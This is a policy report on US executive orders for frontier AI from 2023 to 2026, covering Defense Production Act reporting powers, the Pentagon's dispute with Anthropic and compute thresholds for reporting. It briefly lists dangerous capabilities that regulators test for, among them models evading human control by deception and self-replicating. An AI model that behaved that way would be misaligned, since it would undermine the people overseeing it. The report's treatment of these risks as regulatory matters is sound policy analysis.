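# Governing frontier AI by executive order: reporting requirements and their design

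## What an executive order is, and the orders on frontier AI since 2023

Since October 2023, two American presidents have tried to steer the companies that build the most capable AI models without waiting for Congress to legislate. Both used executive orders, which are signed, published instructions from the president to federal agencies. Joe Biden's 2023 order had the Commerce Department collect reports from AI developers. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and in June 2026 he signed his own order, under which developers may let the government test their models before release. An executive order can require from private developers only what Congress has already allowed the government to demand, and anything further depends on what they are willing to give.

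### The models in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs the model on huge quantities of data and adjusts these numbers step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is often given in floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the usual way computers store numbers that are not whole. The measure appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

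Each president also defined his own category of model for the agencies to use. Biden's was the "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, defines it as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Trump's category, the "covered frontier model", is narrower and covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security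 Agency (NSA) sets through a classified benchmarking process.

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to find a system's flaws and dangerous capabilities, often by acting as an attacker would. Developers do much of it themselves. The government's main body for testing models is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was renamed again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. This report calls it CAISI throughout.

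### From the president to the company

No statute defines executive orders, and the Constitution does not mention them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the power to issue them is nonetheless considered an inherent part of the presidency. In what is now regarded as one of the first executive orders, George Washington asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. This was a reporting requirement, but it applied only to the government's own officers.

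An executive order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated. It cannot make new law, as The Conference Board, a business research group, points out. Its legal force extends only as far as the constitutional or statutory provision behind it, and without such a provision the order only manages the president's own staff.

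An executive order leads to a reporting duty in three steps. The president instructs a department to collect the information. The department finds a statute that lets it demand the information, and uses that authority to send out a compulsory survey or issue a rule. The company must then comply. Biden's order instructed the Department of Commerce, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed developers and proposed a reporting rule. Without a statute, Commerce could still have asked for the information, but the companies could have declined.

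This indirectness is normal. A House committee wrote in 1957 that executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly," in a passage that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls widely accepted. AGORA's editors likewise class Biden's order as applying primarily to the government, although its demands on companies received much attention.

Congress sometimes gives a power directly to the president, however, and he can then use an order to prohibit private parties from doing something. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, George H. W. Bush issued an order banning financial transactions with Iraq. The ban got its legal force from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions once he has declared an emergency.

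The chain also determines whom a company can take to court. The Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies must act. Richards notes that challengers therefore contest the agency's action or ask a judge to stop the officials who enforce the order, and that a court can set the agency's action aside if it is inconsistent with the governing statute. So a weak legal basis may cause no visible trouble until months after the signing, when an agency tries to use it.

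Under a procedure John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft executive order goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which collects comments from the agencies concerned. The Justice Department then checks the draft's form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors before it returns to the president. Three rounds of drafts and comments are common. But Kennedy's procedure is itself only an executive order, with no penalty for ignoring it, and presidents have issued important orders without following it.

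### Statutes, rules, memoranda and promises

A statute is an act of Congress, and a president cannot repeal it. One statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, matters to nearly everything below. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Biden used this definition in his order, and Trump has used it in two of his. Biden's order is not a statute, although the U.S. Code prints it right beneath the definition in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, under the heading "Executive Documents".

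Agencies make rules under powers that a statute gives them. They usually do so through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, receives public comments and then issues a binding final rule. A company that breaks a final rule faces any penalties the statute provides. A proposed rule isn't binding, and BIS proposed its reporting rule in 2024 but never finalized it.

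A "memorandum" can be either a presidential memorandum or an OMB memorandum. A presidential memorandum is close to an executive order under another title. Richards finds no clear difference of substance between the forms of presidential directive, though a statute may require a particular one. Publication requirements can differ, however. Federal law requires presidents to publish most orders and proclamations of general application in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but Richards cites one legal scholar who argues that a president can avoid this requirement by calling the document something else. In an OMB memorandum, the budget office instructs agencies on how to run their affairs, as it did in M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered how agencies use and buy AI.

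A voluntary agreement needs no statute. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of independent directors. The Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), reported in December that the companies had promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. No agency can fine them for missing the date. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), warns that a company that breaks a public promise may still face claims of deceptive practice, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if the breach amounts to misleading investors. These risks arise under general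 law, and only because the company chose to make the promise.

### The orders, 2023 to 2026

Six orders make up the record on frontier AI, counting the one that did the revoking.

| Date signed | Order | What the president wanted from developers | What he told officials to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 14110 (Biden) | Reports on the training, security and testing of dual-use foundation models, compulsory through the Commerce Department | Collect the reports; write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming within 270 days; many tasks on other subjects |
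| 20 January 2025 | 14148 (Trump) | Nothing; it revoked Order 14110 | Review federal actions taken under the revoked documents |
| 23 January 2025 | 14179 (Trump) | Nothing | Find actions under Order 14110 that conflict with the new policy, and suspend, revise or rescind them; write an AI action plan within 180 days |
| 11 December 2025 | 14365 (Trump) | Nothing yet | Challenge state AI laws in court; consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws |
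| 2 June 2026 | 14409 (Trump) | Voluntary government access to covered frontier models, starting at most 30 days before trusted partners receive them | Strengthen cyber defences within 30 days; build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework within 60 |
| 29 September 2026 | 14434 (Trump) | Nothing | Write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence"; propose a legal definition within 60 days |

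Only two of the six orders contain a request to developers, compulsory in Biden's and voluntary in Trump's order of June 2026. Biden's request was a small part of a broad order that set out eight principles, covering subjects such as security, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy, and gave agencies work under each. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages and deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity and observes that it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

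Trump revoked Order 14110 through a one-line entry, item (ggg), in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. Its opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but includes no reason for revoking the AI order. Trump gave his reasons three days later in Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), where he described certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

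Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, though accounts sometimes attribute the revocation to Order 14179. The mistake is easy to make because Trump wrote in Order 14365 of December 2025, also in the Federal Register (2025), that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Order 14179. But Order 14179 already described Order 14110 as "revoked", and in a letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), Trump attributed the revocation to Order 14148.

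Other presidential actions belong to the same policy but are peripheral to frontier oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Order 14179 had called for, and an order from the same month against federal use of AI models with ideological biases. The July order concerns what the government uses, so a developer with no federal customers could ignore it.

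All five Trump orders in the table close with the same routine provisions. Agencies keep their legal powers, they must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money that Congress has appropriated, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. The last provision affects how the deadlines work. The 60 days for the voluntary testing framework ran out on 1 August 2026. If the agencies had done nothing by then, no company or citizen could have sued under the order to make them act, so the pressure to meet such a deadline comes from inside the government.

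### "Super Intelligence"

The order of 29 September 2026 requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change older regulations, orders or contracts. The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. A week before the order, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

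In the AI literature, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. As a federal term, it for now covers exactly what the 2020 statute calls artificial intelligence, so a modest program for sorting mail could qualify. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November 2026, to send him draft legislation with a new definition, and Arnold & Porter stress that only Congress can change the one in the statute. If Congress did, every law that relies on the definition could cover more or less than it does now. The order places no duty on private parties. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but the post is not an executive order and named no penalty.

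This report keeps the term "AI" because the statute and the earlier orders use it. "SI" appears only in official names.

### What a reporting duty has to settle

Anyone drafting a reporting requirement, in an executive order or elsewhere, has to decide on what basis the government asks for information, who must report, what they must hand over, and when. The orders in the table show how widely these choices can differ. Biden relied on a defense statute, whereas Trump in June 2026 relied on the developers' consent. Who must report depends on the threshold. One based on training compute can apply before a model exists, but one based on cyber capability requires a model that can already be tested. Developers could be required to describe their plans, share the results of their own red-teaming, or give access to the model itself. The timing depends on the purpose, because reports before training,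 before release and after an accident serve different ends.

A reporting requirement also needs a recipient. The Commerce Department was to collect the reports under Order 14110, while the NSA's director decides which models are covered under Order 14409. The recipient has to protect the reports, because competitors and attackers would want to steal a file on a model's dangerous capabilities. Order 14409 therefore makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Compelled disclosure may also violate the First Amendment, and Trump told the Commerce Department to look for that problem in state AI laws.

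An official who receives a report that a model can break into power stations may have the power to stop its release, to ask for changes, or only to warn other agencies. In section 3 of Order 14409, Trump specified that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

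## The legal power to demand reports from developers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Most of the controversy concerns the act's subsidies and powers over production, but Biden's AI order relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information.

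### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555) allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make people keep records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Biden used only the milder of these powers and asked developers for information, reports and records.

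These demands can go to "any person", including a developer with no defense contracts. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The word "includes" leaves room for other uses, but each must still serve a provision of the act.

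Before an inquiry starts, a competent authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no federal agency already holds adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet in 2023, when no agency was systematically collecting data on the training of frontier models. It could become harder to meet as CAISI tests more of these models, because a developer might argue that the government already has the data it is requesting.

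If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully withholding required information is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the deterrent is a criminal conviction or a court order.

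The section also gives the company some protection. The company can send certified copies and keep its originals, and anyone under subpoena may bring a lawyer. If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS said in its 2024 proposal that it would treat everything developers submitted as confidential, so outside researchers and the public would not have seen the reports.

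### How the power reached BIS

Congress gave the power to the president. In Executive Order 13603 of 2012, Barack Obama delegated it, along with other DPA powers, to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. The bureau already had regulations for surveying industries. On 26 January 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have added regular reporting to the same regulations.

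None of this required a new statute or office, which helps explain how Commerce could survey the companies within three months of Biden's signature. A president could also move the questioning of AI developers to another department without going to Congress. Trump has since made a similar change for certain DPA energy powers, giving the Interior and Energy Departments independent authority over them alongside Commerce, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act*.

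### BIS's argument from the defense industry

BIS had to connect questions about AI safety with the national defense as the DPA defines it. Its reasoning, in the proposed rule of September 2024, started from products that the military already buys. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to improve accuracy and maneuverability. Satellite and radar manufacturers use them to pick signals out of noise, and developers of security software use them to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products, and other countries are working to build such models into their own defenses. BIS argued that American defense manufacturers will therefore need these models to stay competitive, and that the government must be ready to make sure manufacturers can get them.

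BIS based its questions for developers on this premise. To judge whether the supply is adequate, officials need to know who is developing these models and who owns the hardware needed to develop them. They also need to know how developers train and test a model, because an unreliable one built into military equipment could injure or kill people. A model that an enemy can disable or manipulate is equally unsuitable, so BIS wanted details of the developers' cybersecurity.

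So far, the inquiry resembles an ordinary industrial survey. A government that plans to buy a component may reasonably ask who makes it, whether it works and how easily someone could sabotage it.

BIS also asked for the results of red-teaming on dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons easier to develop, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. These results have little bearing on whether a tank manufacturer should use the model. BIS wanted them because foreign adversaries or other hostile groups might use the model against the United States. The government could use the results to decide whether to invest in defenses or whether developers needed better safeguards against theft and misuse.

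### Was this really about defense production?

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that Biden had stretched the DPA beyond its text and historical purposes. It argued that the scope of the president's powers depends on what counts as "national defense". The statutory definition covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

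Within weeks of the signing, the law firm Morrison Foerster asked in a November 2023 client note, *The AI Executive Order*, whether the compelled disclosures fell within the DPA's definition, but left the question open.

The critics' best evidence is Biden's stated purpose. He called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and BIS published its full argument about tanks and radar more than ten months later. A judge might conclude that the Commerce Department had found its reason after the fact. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 2019 when it rejected the same department's explanation for putting a citizenship question on the census because it seemed contrived.

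The statute's text gives the government a stronger argument. Section 705 lets the president decide what information is appropriate, and the definition of national defense is broader than the phrase suggests. Congress added critical infrastructure to it in 2003, in the same law that confirmed the power to conduct industry studies. A model that can break into a power grid's control systems clearly bears on protecting critical infrastructure. But when BIS quoted the definition in its proposal, it left that part out. It therefore justified the cyber questions mainly by the needs of defense manufacturers, although protecting critical infrastructure would have been a more direct justification.

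The results on biological weapons could fit under emergency preparedness. The definition quoted by Morrison Foerster covers measures to prepare for or minimise the effects of a hazard on the civilian population. Even then, officials would have to explain which activity under the DPA the information would serve. Wanting to know whether a model is dangerous would not be enough, but an investment in defenses against the danger could qualify, because the act has a separate title for such investments.

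No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covers these demands. BIS never issued a final rule that a company could have challenged, and Trump revoked the order less than a year after the survey. The companies also had little to gain from a public lawsuit over a confidential questionnaire. In September 2026, Fox News reported experts' warnings that the government had still never tested these older powers against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

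### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

The DPA now has three titles. Section 705 is in Title VII, which contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. Title III lets the government lend to manufacturers, subsidise them or promise to buy their products. Title I lets it compel production, and in February 2026 the Pentagon appeared ready to use that power on an AI company.

Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its Pentagon contract ruled out both uses. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, first published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded from the available reporting that Hegseth probably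 meant Title I.

Title I combines two powers. The government can move its orders to the front of the queue, so that it gets the same product as other customers but sooner. Defense officials do this regularly, including for software, and the law on it is settled. The government can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions it chooses. It rationed aluminium and copper in this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein calls these broader powers "largely untested".

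Much would depend on whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. Suppose it demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions. Officials could say that they are changing only the terms of sale, not the model, which the broad wording of the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. Under Commerce Department regulations, companies may by default refuse a priority order for something they do not supply. Rozenshtein considered the question open, but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

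An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could answer that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein adds that forced retraining might violate the First Amendment if choices about training count as editorial choices, a question no court has settled.

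The information power burdens a company far less than Title I would under its broad reading. A developer that answers a section 705 survey gives up some secrecy and staff time but keeps control of its model and its choice of customers, which it could lose under that reading of Title I. Biden's use of the DPA makes it harder for Anthropic or any other developer to claim that the act does not cover AI at all, though some demands under it could still be unlawful. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called even Biden's reporting requirements "overreach".

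The dispute then moved to a different measure, designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The administration has been fighting in federal court to do so, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the label fits badly with a DPA order, which presupposes that the company's technology is essential to the country.

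### Foreign customers and federal contracts

Biden relied on IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign transactions, to seek reports from cloud companies. His order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and authorised the department to use the president's IEEPA powers to do so. The act suits this purpose because the customers are foreign. It requires that the threat behind the emergency come at least substantially from abroad and that a foreign country or national have an interest in the transaction. It therefore does not cover an American company that trains a model on its own computers for American users.

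The courts have also become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed under the act, and Rozenshtein cites the decision as a recent use of the major questions doctrine. Requiring reports on some foreign customers is far less burdensome than taxing much of the country's imports, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a cloud rule would survive. A future president would still have to expect courts to examine the statute's wording more closely.

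Federal agencies can set conditions in their contracts, as any large customer can, without any power to compel developers. A developer that dislikes the conditions can decline the business. Hegseth took this approach in January 2026, when he told the Defense Department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, also uses procurement. It gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures and requires vendors to get government approval before they modify a system that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

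Agencies could use the same method to obtain test results or incident reports from their suppliers, but it would not cover a developer that might build a dangerous model without selling anything to the government. The threat to Anthropic also shows that officials who have compulsory powers may still resort to them if a developer declines.

### What needs an act of Congress

A licensing regime would forbid a developer to release a model until the government had approved it. No statute expressly gives an agency that power over AI models, so an executive order cannot supply it. Trump disclaimed any intention to create such a regime in June 2026. A president also cannot add penalties to section 705 or use it to stop a release. If a developer reported alarming test results under that section, officials could warn others and prepare for the danger, but they would need another law to block the model.

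On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave its go-ahead in July. The Center for American Progress sees these events as a licensing system that Congress never authorised.

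That description fairly describes the practical effect, but it groups together measures with different legal weight. An export control is compulsory, and Congress has given Commerce authority over exports in separate legislation, while a request to delay a launch is not binding. The think tank infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, though OpenAI did not say so. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, says more generally that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power is available. Developers can challenge a formal order in court, but if a company gives way to pressure, judges have nothing to review.

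The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider creating an explicit power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal.

### A power with an expiry date

Trump said in September 2026 that the government already had the power to rein in AI threats through the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws. Phillips reported the remark on 18 September, under a headline about the DPA's expiry in December.

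Most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). After the act lapsed in October 2025, Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, then in December extended it to 30 September 2026. It now expires on 11 December 2026, the same day as the temporary law that funds the government, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

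Lawyers could disagree about whether the section 705 power would survive a lapse of the DPA. The section gives the president the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But a note under the section in the U.S. Code refers to the act's general expiry clause, and section 705 is not among the four provisions listed as exempt in a February note by the Congressional Research Service (2026). A developer that received a demand during a lapse would have a serious argument for refusing it. The government could cite the two-year wording, or try section 4818 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a nearly identical information power outside the DPA. That power serves different defense statutes, so officials would have to justify their questions again.

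One of the exempt provisions allows the government and private companies to make voluntary agreements for the national defense. Trump invoked this power for munitions production in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The provision could support cooperation with AI developers during a lapse, but it would not require an unwilling company to answer questions.

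A House bill, H.R. 7688, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the act until 30 September 2031. It would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and bar the president from using the reporting power to collect sensitive personal data. It would also limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which could make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out.

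Judging by the Congressional Research Service's summary, the bill does not expressly settle whether section 705 covers AI safety tests. But it would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which could provide a clearer legal basis for questions about a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed attaching the legislation to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress had not completed the authorization bill by 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.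 Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorization bill to move together with the defense spending bill. If the outgoing Congress fails to renew the DPA, the decision will pass to a new Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

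## Who must report: thresholds of computing power and their alternatives

Section 705 lets the government question "any person", so a president who wants reports on frontier AI must choose whom to ask. If the Commerce Department had surveyed everyone who trains a model, it would have received thousands of reports on systems such as spam filters and shopping recommendations. Biden limited the requirement by using a capability-based definition and a set of numerical thresholds.

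### A definition by capability, a trigger by number

Section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has broad training, at least tens of billions of parameters and dangerous capabilities, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. Under the definition, the model also generally learns by self-supervision, which means that it predicts parts of its training material and needs no human labels.

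The condition about dangerous capabilities matters most and is the hardest to apply. Biden set no tests or passing scores for it, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a model performs at a "high level". He also wanted reports on planned work, before there is anything to test, so he applied the requirement to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. He told the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would trigger a report, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

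Until the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds, the interim ones in Biden's order applied. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster also had to report it if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity for training AI of at least 10^20 operations per second.

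These thresholds only partly matched the definition. Biden applied them to "any model" above the threshold, so a video generator trained with more than 10^26 operations would have counted even if it posed no serious risk. A model with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition however well it could hack, and would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold too. Under the rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024, developers would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, and BIS would then have sent them detailed questions, mostly about dual-use foundation models.

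### What it takes to reach 10^26

Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. When the model processes a token during training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

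If a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, the training run uses about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 10^26, operations, which is right at the reporting threshold. A model half the size would need twice as many tokens to reach it. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so their advertised size can overstate the computing power used to train them.

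The threshold for biological models is far easier to reach. By the same formula, a model with 10 billion parameters crosses 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of sequence data. BIS left these models out of its 2024 proposal and said a separate survey would cover them.

A computing threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. AI chips typically multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which a developer could count as one operation or two. BIS specified two, in line with industry practice. A developer that counted each step as one would have calculated 5 × 10^25 operations for the 500-billion-parameter run and concluded that it did not have to report.

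Biden's executive order set the reporting threshold above the computing power used to train the models of 2023. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that the training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At their full rated speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Together, the two estimates imply that the chips' utilisation, the fraction of their rated speed spent on useful work, was about a third. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

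### Clusters, and the changes BIS proposed

In 2024, BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but changed many of the provisions around it. It invited comments on the new cluster conditions as possible updates, although the proposed rule already included them.

| | Order 14110, interim triggers (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, with "training" defined to include fine-tuning |
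| Biological sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

The words "without sparsity" make the largest difference. Nvidia's chips can skip some arithmetic when a model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) for the H100, the successor to the A100, which assumes that pattern. Developers seldom train models this way, and without it the chip is half as fast. A cluster needs about 50,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the advertised speed, and about 101,000 without sparsity. BIS would have doubled the number of H100s a company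 could own before it had to report the cluster.

Neither Biden nor BIS specified whether to measure a chip's speed using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. These figures assume 16-bit numbers, but the H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. A company that trains in 8-bit could therefore reach the threshold with about 50,000 chips, even under BIS's wording.

The networking change also excludes clusters with slow links, which are poorly suited to training the largest models because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results. Dropping the single-building condition includes more clusters. Under Biden's wording, a company might have avoided a report by dividing its machines between two neighbouring data centres. BIS would have counted them together if "data center networking" of sufficient speed connected them, although it did not explain how far apart the buildings could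 be.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second at 40% utilisation. It can therefore train a model that reaches the separate reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days. Clusters have grown much larger since these thresholds were set. In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, it could reach 10^26 operations in just over four days.

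### Zero to 15 companies

BIS's proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It defined companies to include universities and research centres. It did not require a Chinese developer training a model in China to report, however capable the model was.

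In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It said "all or virtually all models in use" were still below the compute threshold. The range is oddly wide given that BIS had surveyed these companies in January, and may be partly due to its duty of confidentiality. BIS expected the number to rise but said updated thresholds might limit the increase.

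The first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, but only two above 10^26. It was fairly confident in its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The other model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 was speculative, with a plausible range from half to twice the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25.

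Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment give 10 and 80 models for 2027. These projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or among the best of their time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which starts from the total stock of computing power, forecasts between 45 and 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies training such models would grow more slowly, because one developer can train several.

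Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures because developers often do not disclose their training compute. When Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores and checked the method against models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates can show a trend, but they cannot establish whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. A compulsory report would establish this if the developer counted honestly.

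### Compute as a proxy for danger

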